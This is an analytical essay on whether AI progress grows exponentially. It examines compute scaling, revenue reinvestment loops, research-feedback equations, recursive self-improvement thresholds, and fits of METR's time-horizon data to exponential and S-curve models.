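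Since 2024 developers have also put much more compute into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that RL scales "surprisingly poorly", because most of the benefit comes from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord predicted that the boost from adding compute would roughly halve, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026. He thought RL training could still grow tenfold before it matched the initial training on text, and perhaps tenfold again. He also allowed that new methods might take over as old ones ran out, so that a long upward trend would be a series of stacked S-curves.

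None of this makes compute grow like savings earning interest, because a finished model does not add chips to the data centre, and someone has to pay for the next, larger run.

### A straight line that needs exponential spending

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This rule of thumb is close to the scaling laws, because a power law with an exponent as small as 0.05 looks almost like a logarithm over a moderate range. It also fits OpenAI's chart for o1, an early reasoning model, whose accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

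Take a test on which the score rises by 10 points whenever compute grows tenfold:

score = 100 + 10 × log₁₀ C

The table shows what happens if compute grows fivefold a year for three years and then only doubles each year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 250 | 500 |
| Score | 100 | 107 | 114 | 121 | 124 | 127 |

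The score rises by a steady 7 points a year because compute is multiplied by the same factor every year. When that factor drops from 5 to 2, the gain falls to 3 points a year, about 43% of what it was (log 2 ÷ log 5). Spending has to grow exponentially for the score to keep rising in a straight line.

Compute grows by 250 units in the fifth year, more than developers in this example used in the first three years combined, yet progress is less than half as fast. If developers instead added 100 units every year after the third, the annual gains would shrink from 2.6 points to 1.6 and then 1.2. Someone who plotted only the scores might conclude that AI was "hitting a wall", although the relation between compute and scores had not changed.

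Cheaper hardware would reduce the slowdown. If budgets stopped growing but a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the score would still gain about 1.5 points a year, roughly a fifth of the original pace. That progress has no obvious end date, but a forecast based on the fast years would be far too high.

Better algorithms help too. Ord cites Epoch's estimates that compute has grown about fourfold a year and that algorithmic improvements have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. In the example, the growth in compute adds 6.0 points a year and the algorithmic improvements add 4.8. These improvements shift the curve without changing its shape, so the next 10 points still take ten times as much compute as the last 10.

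The lack of an agreed unit of intelligence weakens Altman's rule, but Altman, like the sceptics, places the exponential growth in the inputs. His optimism rests on a separate claim, that the economic value of a linear rise in intelligence grows "super-exponential[ly]", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. This claim concerns how much customers value intelligence rather than scaling laws, and *Three Observations* offers no measurements of that value to support it.

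### Revenue as reinvested interest

OpenAI has described its business in almost the same terms as a savings account. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, sets out a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and customers' money buys more compute. "The cycle compounds," writes Friar, who is OpenAI's chief financial officer. Her figures look remarkably regular:

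| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |

OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes the same loop, in which better models lead to wider adoption and more investment. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, extends it to chips and devices. Of the candidates for the role of interest, this loop is the most like a bank account because it involves money that a company can reinvest.

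Ord finds the match between the two rows suspiciously good. If compute were driving revenue, revenue would have to rise almost exactly in proportion to it, whereas the loss in Kaplan's law falls only as the 0.05th power of compute. That proportion would also have to hold while OpenAI changed how it trained models, ran out of easy new customers and lost some of its market to competitors. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, or that the company sets prices to keep pace with its investment. He doubts that a tenfold increase in compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

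His explanation does not rule out a cycle. In a cycle of reinvestment, revenue pays for compute and compute raises revenue. Ord accepts something like the first step, but the three years of figures cannot establish that compute raises revenue, or show whether each new round of investment earns as much as the last. A bank guarantees that return by contract, but a company has to find customers who will pay for the improvement.

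Ord was replying to Ben West, who had pointed out a difficulty for the cycle. If the value of an AI's work depends on the human wages it replaces, a task that takes a person twice as long is worth twice as much, so the income from longer tasks cannot cover a compute bill that more than doubles. West called this an "implausible simplification" and asked for evidence of how a model's value changes with its capabilities. The time horizon is not such evidence, because it does not measure what customers pay.

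To the extent that outside capital pays for new data centres, OpenAI resembles a saver who doubles her balance by making larger deposits rather than by earning interest. Her balance grows only as long as she can find more money to put in.

### Research that builds on research

Knowledge seems a more promising source of compounding, because a good idea can help researchers to find the next one. Economists often model this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

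dA/dt = k × A^φ × R^λ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is the amount of research and k is a constant. In AI, A might be algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

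The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. Better tools raise it, and the exhaustion of easy ideas lowers it. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more people do research at the same time. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress.

In the table, R is constant, so the same number of equally productive researchers works every year. All four cases start at a level of 1 with an initial growth rate of 50% a year, and differ only in φ.

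| φ | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | infinite |

With φ below 1, technology keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. With φ equal to 1, growth is exponential, and the equation has the same form as the one for a bank deposit. With φ above 1, growth accelerates until the equation gives an infinite value after a finite time. Real technology would run into a limit before then, so the equation would stop being usable.

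In most industries φ appears to be well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on fields from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress required more and more researchers. They say studies of software and AI algorithms have also found φ below 1. Earlier discoveries may well help with later ones in these fields, but not enough to keep the growth rate constant without additional effort.

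Technology can still grow exponentially if research effort does. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If R grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. If A grows at rate g, the bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives:

g = λn ÷ (1−φ)

With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.75 and research effort growing at 40% a year, the growth rate of technology tends towards 60% a year. (All rates in this part of the calculation are continuous.) If effort grows at only 20%, the growth rate of technology tends towards 30%, and its doubling time rises from about 14 months to about 28. If effort stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero.

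The result does not require a particular value of φ. When A grows faster than the formula predicts, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and progress slows; when A grows more slowly, progress speeds up. Economists would therefore expect a long, regular exponential trend in a field whose inputs have grown exponentially for years. The regularity comes from the growth of the inputs, so a change in that growth will eventually change the trend.

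*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a version of this equation, with compute for experiments as the research input, to forecast METR's time horizon. It assumes that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that the horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute. If the horizon doubles every four months while compute grows fivefold a year, it would double about every nine months once compute only doubled each year.

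They then applied the relation to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. Their central forecast for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the forecast was seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delays are more informative than the dates, because the dates are based on the older seven-month doubling time and on spending plans reported in 2025.

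Two series that both grow exponentially will always look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope on logarithmic scales explained about 91% of the remaining variation in horizon. Correcting for models trained on too little data raised this to 95%. The largest models still levelled off somewhat, and they do not regard the test as decisive. METR's measured doubling time has since shortened, which is a harder problem for the theory. Unless compute growth accelerated to match, something other than compute must also have changed.

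### When AI does the research

Research effort differs from a saver's wages in one important respect. If AI systems can do research, progress in AI increases the supply of researchers. Suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, so that a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the research equation becomes:

dA/dt = k × A^(φ+λ)

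Growth is exponential only if φ + λ equals exactly 1, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "knife-edge" case. Growth slows down if the sum is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1.

Small departures of φ + λ from 1 are hard to see at first. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, it reaches 3.7 after two years when φ + λ is 0.9, 4.1 when it is 1 and 4.5 when it is 1.1. Measurements might be too noisy to distinguish these values. After ten years, A is about 200, 1,100 and 169,000 respectively.

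A savings account grows exponentially because the contract sets the exponent on the balance to 1. An epidemic has an exponent of about 1 for as long as every infected person has the same chance of meeting someone susceptible. No comparable reason is known for AI research, where φ depends on how quickly good ideas run out and λ on how well researchers can work in parallel, so it would be a coincidence if the two added up to 1.

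In practice, AI does some of the research and people do the rest, and both have growing amounts of compute. If a is AI's share, total effort is H^(1−a) × A^a, where H is everything that does not come from AI progress. With the same φ and λ as before and H growing at 40% a year, technology's growth rate settles at 60% if AI's share is zero, 80% if it is a third and 120% if it is a half. At two thirds, the feedback reaches the threshold and growth no longer settles at a steady rate.

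Up to that threshold, feedback speeds up progress, but progress still depends on outside inputs and would slow if they stopped growing. An acceleration from 60% to 80% could therefore happen even if AI were a long way from improving itself without help.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, develops the comparison with epidemics by defining a reproduction number for AI research:

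R_AI = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research (not the share above), χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the next improvement becomes. Suppose an improvement could make research 12% more productive, half of that gain is lost, and the next improvement is 8% harder. The reproduction number is then 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, and the effect of the improvement fades over successive generations of models. If only a fifth of the gain is lost, the number is 1.2 and the effect grows.

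In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing this number, just as more infected travellers can raise case counts without making a disease more contagious. Fast growth on a benchmark therefore doesn't prove that AI research has become self-sustaining. Research could also be self-sustaining while growth is slow, since an epidemic with a reproduction number just above 1 starts slowly too.

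The speed of growth also depends on the time between generations. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between one model and its successor, an improvement's effect takes almost two years to double, however many researchers work on it. Several laboratories can together have a reproduction number above 1 even if each would be below 1 alone. If an improvement at either of two companies produces 0.7 of a further improvement at the same company and 0.4 at the other, the combined reproduction number is 1.1. And just as an epidemic can run out of susceptible people, a line of research can run out of good ideas, which raises σ and brings the reproduction number back below 1.

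Nobody has measured Burtsev's quantities directly. In the nearest estimate, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if a one-point rise in the ECI makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain today is 9%.

A steady exponential trend in AI needs either exponentially growing inputs or an exact balance between feedback and increasing difficulty. A savings account needs neither, so the comparison with compound interest doesn't explain the mechanism even where the curve matches. AI development so far looks more like an account whose owner keeps making larger deposits, with some interest on top. Extrapolation may still work well, because inputs can grow reliably for years, but the forecaster has to ask where further growth in inputs will come from.

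### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether full automation would push AI research over the threshold depends on how quickly software improvements get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to estimate this from past data. They asked what would happen if AI could do every part of AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed.

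Their toy model begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and an infinite number of doublings fit into eight months. Growth is exponential only if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

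Eth and Davidson summarise these possibilities in a single number, r, the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. An r of 1 is the knife-edge case. In the research equation, r corresponds to λ ÷ (1−φ), so the earlier example with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75 has an r of 1.5. The formula for g also suggests a way to estimate r from history, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Eth and Davidson do this for algorithms in general and get an r of about 4, because efficiency has improved by a median of 28% a year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7%.

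They took most of their other estimates from Epoch:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as SAT problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, for which Epoch's range is 0.8 to 2.4. They then raise the estimate, perhaps by a factor of two, for improvements made after a model's main training, and plausibly by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because experiments would be scarcer if hardware were fixed. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", though they are not confident either way.

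Growth differs greatly across that range. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Even a "fizzle" can therefore involve a year of very fast progress. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, and the fifth takes less than a week. Eth and Davidson think an r of exactly 1 is very unlikely to arise by itself, but say people might deliberately keep growth near that level. During the Covid pandemic, governments tightened restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, and they might respond to AI progress in the same way.

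Critics have good reason to doubt that these estimates carry over to AI research as a whole. Recognising images, solving logic puzzles and playing chess are much narrower problems than building a general AI researcher. The computer vision data cover about ten years and the reinforcement learning data only four, and Epoch's researchers warned of serious methodological problems in every estimate. Defenders could answer that a narrow field may run out of ideas sooner than a broad one, so returns in general AI research might be better. We can't tell from the data whether the estimates are too high or too low. But Epoch's range for computer vision already extends below 1, and the upward adjustments that follow are informal guesses.

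Growing compute could also have inflated the historical values of r. Suppose software efficiency grew at 28% a year while the number of researchers grew at 20%. If researchers are the only input counted, r is 1.4. If compute for experiments grew at 100% a year and mattered as much as researchers did, total effort grew at 60%, and r is only about 0.5. Whitfill and colleagues go further and treat experimental compute as the only input, which rules out a software explosion by assumption.

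Eth and Davidson respond that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. Researchers could also learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But they concede that past researchers may have been making the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware made possible, and that these would run out if hardware stopped growing.

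Eth and Davidson also consider the months developers need to train a new model. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to shorten training and the remaining factor of 10 to build a better system. They therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, provided each training run can be shorter than the last.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) says that many advances in AI come from exploring data and following hunches, which is hard to turn into a score that an AI can optimise. For instance, when the developers of a model called Tülu 3 added a small set of artificial examples of following instructions, the model also improved at mathematics and reasoning. The essay calls this a lucky find, and argues that progress has been too closely tied to growing compute to become a self-sustaining loop. A reply beneath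 the essay points out that an AI able to do all of AI research would, by definition, be able to do the messy parts too. *AI 2027*, the scenario under discussion, had already allowed about five years of unaided human work to get from automated programming to that point.

The reply is right about full automation, but the years before it matter more for interpreting today's trends. As long as people do the messy parts of research, AI's share of the work stays below 100%, and r can exceed 1 without progress becoming self-sustaining. With the r of 1.5 in the earlier example, AI's share has to reach two thirds for progress to sustain itself. With an r of 1.1, it has to exceed 90%. With an r below 1, even complete automation is not enough unless hardware or some other input keeps growing.

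## What the measured trends show when curves are fitted to them

Doubling times should be getting shorter if AI systems are speeding up AI research, and longer if compute or good ideas are running out. The published trends allow a rough check, but the result depends on which models a forecaster includes, which curve they fit and how they measure its errors.

### METR's straight line

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR plotted the logarithm of each model's 50% time horizon against the model's release date and found the straight line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points:

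log₂ h = a + b × release date

For 12 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, the slope b gave a doubling time of 207 days.

METR tested how much chance could have affected this figure by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts to make 10,000 variants of its data, then fitting a line to each. The middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days.

METR trusts the slope of its trend line more than any single point on it. Some one-hour tasks are much easier for AI than others, and if METR happened to pick easy ones, every model would look better, which would raise the line without changing its slope. This argument is weaker for the newest models, because their time horizons depend mostly on the longest tasks, which older models nearly always failed. If those tasks are easy for their length, the line becomes too steep.

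*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR compared the exponential with linear growth in minutes and with a hyperbola, a superexponential curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR also fitted an S-curve, but the fitted curve's inflection point was far in the future.

The exponential fitted to METR's time horizons had an R² of 0.98, but that doesn't rule out a recent change of pace. R² measures errors relative to the whole range of the data, which is nearly 12 doublings, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. If the doubling time had dropped from seven months to four for the final year, the last model would be only 1.3 doublings above the old line. The horizon for o3 was already further above the line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and METR said the trend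 might have sped up in 2024.

### Doubling times by period

METR's later estimates of the doubling time are shorter than those in the 2025 paper, especially for recent models. The table lists both sets, with the yearly growth that each estimate implies.

| Tests and models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Original suite, same period, 80% horizon | 204 days | 3.5-fold |
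| Original suite, models from 2024 | 143 days | 5.9-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days | 37-fold |
| Enlarged suite of January 2026, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Enlarged suite, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Enlarged suite, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR had a good explanation for the extreme result on SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of real programming problems. People guessed how long each problem would take an engineer already familiar with the code, and their guesses were furthest below METR's own timings on the easiest problems. That makes weak models' horizons too short, which exaggerates the growth from weak to strong models.

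Part of the drop to 89 days comes from the new tasks. On the old suite, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days. Doubling every 109 days means tenfold growth a year, while doubling every 89 days means seventeenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January update, used the tenfold figure and compared it with about threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' compute and could no longer expand so quickly.

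The March 2026 correction, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, matters less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If it applied only to the last model in a series whose horizons had doubled every 89 days for nearly two years, the average doubling time would rise to about 93 days.

The starting date matters more. On METR's enlarged suite, the best models of early 2024 still had time horizons of about four minutes, no better than GPT-4 a year earlier. A line that starts in 2024 begins at the end of this pause and includes all of the faster growth that followed. A line that starts in 2023 also includes the pause, which helps explain its longer doubling time of 131 days. Both lines fit well, so someone can choose the starting date that supports their case for fast or slow progress.

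Other organisations have also found faster growth. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, on data up to December 2025. The score rose roughly 15 points a year after the change, which implies a rate of about 8 before it. Five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so these rates imply doubling times of 7.5 months before the change and 4 months after it, close to METR's old and new figures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, revised its doubling time for cybersecurity tasks from 8 months to 4.7. However, the move to multi-step benchmarks could have produced some of the 2024 acceleration.

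The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also have exaggerated the fast growth. Leading models crossed most of that stretch during 2024, when a modest gain in ability was enough to multiply the horizon several times. But growth stayed fast above the flat stretch. In Lee's list, the horizon went from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every three and a half months.

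### One exponential, two, or superexponential growth

People describe these figures in three ways. The first is a single exponential with a doubling time of about seven months, which would make the faster growth since 2024 a temporary burst. The second is two exponentials, where the doubling time changed once, in 2024, and has been constant since. The third is superexponential growth, where the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

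People have been quick to choose between exponential and superexponential curves based on one model. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, against 20 for the previous best, tdko called this strong evidence against the superexponential curve of the *AI 2027* scenario, on which the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of the year. Half a year later, Lee recounts, Opus 4.6 doubled the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, a model only two months older, and gave many readers the opposite impression. David Rein of METR warned them, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

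*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in METR's November 2026 update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time in that update is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. A longer comparison is more useful, and the one below shows how the horizon grew, taking a week as 40 hours.

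| Period | Horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to August 2025 | 4 minutes to 3 hours | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | 3 hours to 40 hours | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The pace hardly changed. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the growth in the second row would have taken about 7 months instead of 13. The figures come from different suites and the one-week figure is a round number, so a mild acceleration can't be excluded. But they are evidence against a strong acceleration and against a return to a seven-month doubling time.

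The ECI supports the same conclusion. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, almost the same as its earlier estimate. Two exponentials are therefore the best description so far for publicly available models, though a line with a kink always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more free parameters.

The 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own version of the ECI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. The unreleased models don't fit that reading, and adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

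A jump and a steeper slope look alike for the first few months but then diverge. A series that gains 15 points a year stays 10 points above its old path after a 10-point jump. If its slope doubles instead, it is 15 points above that path after one year and 45 after three.

### An S-curve through the same data

Ge and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania think that the data fit a plateau about as well as they fit an exponential. They took the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art on its original suite, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

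h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, σ is the logistic function, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it bends. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Its mean squared error was 27 squared minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model, the horizon is a product of two technologies:

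h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a language model can do without special training in reasoning. "Reasoning" is the benefit of training it to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. In the fitted model, each follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point on 21 November 2024 for base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, the base technology had begun to level off when reasoning arrived and kept total capability rising, and progress will flatten unless another breakthrough of similar size takes over.

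A theorem supports the idea that several S-curves can look like one exponential. Ge and colleagues multiply k identical S-curves that bend at regular intervals α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × ... × σ(x − kα)

If α is at least 2, the product provably grows roughly like e^(kx) before the first curve bends, keeps growing until the last one bends, and then levels off between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

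Each bend removes one curve's contribution to the growth rate, so the middle phase is not quite an ordinary exponential. With three curves, the successive growth rates are in the ratio 3:2:1. If the product doubles every 4 months at first, it doubles every 6 months after the first bend and every 12 months after the second, and it stops growing after the third. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate shrinks during this phase.

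The percentage growth of an S-curve falls from the start, so a product of S-curves always bends downwards on a logarithmic chart. The theorem therefore describes a series whose growth slows in stages, but METR's data have bent upwards since 2024. The fitted model can bend upwards only because it includes reasoning as 1 + γ₂ × reasoning, which lets a technology that contributed nothing before raise the growth rate for a while. That is a reasonable account of 2024, but it does not follow from the theorem.

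### Testing the S-curve

The comparison of 27 with 340 favours the S-curve for reasons unrelated to the shape of AI progress. METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, then judged both fits by that measure. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137-minute horizon adds 188 squared minutes to the total, while the same 10% error on GPT-4's 4-minute horizon adds 0.16, so GPT-5 counts more than a thousand times as heavily.

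An S-curve can therefore be far off for the older models while adding very little to the total squared error. A logistic curve with its inflection point at about 100 minutes on 6 June 2025, which also passes through GPT-5's result, would give GPT-4 a horizon of less than a second. The measured figure was about four minutes, but that miss adds only about 16 squared minutes to the total. In effect, the S-curve is fitted to a handful of models from late 2024 and 2025, and a smooth curve with three adjustable numbers can follow so few points closely.

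Another result from Ge and colleagues suggests how much the fitting method affects the error. They tried a version of the two-part model in which both technologies grow exponentially. Setting γ₂ to zero turns this version into METR's curve, so its best possible fit cannot have a larger error than METR's. Yet they report a larger error, 2,875. They had fitted the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, and only afterwards measured the errors in minutes. They say that comparing models fitted in such different ways is not fair.

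The curve's ceiling is a better test. A logistic curve is at exactly half its ceiling when it bends. On the original suite, tdko's post gives horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve was therefore at roughly 100 minutes when it bent on 6 June, so its ceiling must be about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

METR had already measured a model above that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 is missing from Ge and colleagues' table, though it came out five days after the newest model there, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview from early January, gives Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes, estimated on the original task suite. To fit that point, their curve would have had to keep climbing where it levels off.

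One model's result can't settle the matter, because METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and half of 4 hours 50 minutes is below the ceiling. Later measurements are harder to dismiss, though they come from the enlarged suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% gives about 5 hours 10 minutes. This is a generous adjustment, since Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%.

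| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | Multiple of the adjusted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | at least 16 hours | at least 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about 40 hours | about 8 |

The low end of the range for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is just below the ceiling, but the two later models are far above it. Adjusting for the change of tasks could not plausibly remove an eightfold gap.

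The two-part model does better because its reasoning curve bends a year later. Ge and colleagues say its projection is much the same as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. A horizon that started at GPT-5's level and doubled every seven months would have reached about 6 hours in June 2026. If the base curve was nearly flat by then, the two-part model's ceiling is at most about twice that, or 12 hours, which the same 55% adjustment raises to about 19 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is twice that adjusted ceiling. METR's original seven-month exponential was also too low, so this result doesn't show that a fixed-rate exponential was right.

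Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They tested their curves on the data they had used to fit them, they had few models to work with, and nobody has validated the assumption that technologies multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their work as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal". In their abstract, however, they go further and deny that the data support exponential growth even over shorter periods. Their more modest claim, that a good exponential fit does not rule out a plateau, still holds even though the particular ceiling they proposed was wrong.

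### Why early data cannot locate a bend

Before an S-curve gets close to its ceiling, the height of the ceiling barely affects it. If K is the ceiling, t₀ the date of the inflection point and k the initial growth rate, the curve is:

h = K ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(−k×t₀) × e^(k×t). The data show its growth rate k and its starting level, but the starting level depends on K and t₀ together. Doubling the ceiling and delaying the inflection by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve the same.

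In the next table, a horizon starts at about one hour and initially doubles every four months. One S-curve has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other 1,000 hours.

| Month | Exponential | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 16 | 13.8 | 15.7 |
| 24 | 64 | 39 | 60 |
| 32 | 256 | 72 | 204 |

After 16 months, the two S-curves differ by 14%. METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by a factor of two, so nobody could tell the curves apart from one such estimate. An S-curve is half its initial exponential at the inflection point. Combining estimates for many models can reveal a gap smaller than a factor of two, but not one smaller than the error the estimates share, such as the error from choosing unusually hard tasks.

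The early sign of an S-curve is a falling percentage growth rate, since the number of minutes added to the time horizon each month keeps rising until the inflection point. The percentage rate falls slowly at first. When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, the rate has fallen by only a tenth, so a doubling time that started at 4 months has lengthened to about 4.4. Estimates of the doubling time have varied by more than that, depending on the task suite and starting date.

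The absence of a visible bend is weak evidence that none is near, because the growth so far fits ceilings of 400 hours and 40,000 hours about equally well. If a model has reached 40 hours, the ceiling cannot be 20, but choosing between the higher ceilings requires other evidence, such as how long compute can keep growing.

Superexponential curves can also be hard to distinguish from exponential ones. In a hyperbola, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before the curve becomes infinite. If that date is ten years away and the doubling time is 4 months, then after one year the doubling time is 3.6 months. Distinguishing that from a constant 4 months requires measuring the time horizon much more accurately than METR now can.

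### The top of the task suite

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. No task in the suite it used in early 2026 took a person more than 30 hours. If β is 0.6 in METR's formula, for example, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve 30-hour tasks 37% of the time. A model with a 40-hour horizon would solve them 56% of the time, so METR would have to extrapolate the curve beyond its longest tasks to estimate that model's horizon.

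Suppose METR had to estimate a model's time horizon from only ten tasks of 24 hours each. The horizon would be 15 hours if the model solved four tasks, 24 hours if it solved five, and 64 hours if it solved seven. Solving three more tasks would therefore raise the estimate from about two working days to about a week and a half. The real estimates are steadier because they also use shorter tasks, but those tasks provide little information about a model's upper limit once it solves nearly all of them.

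The shorter tasks can distort the result. A strong model sometimes fails a trivial task for an odd reason, which makes the whole fitted logistic curve shallower, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% horizon. In March 2026 METR estimated that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

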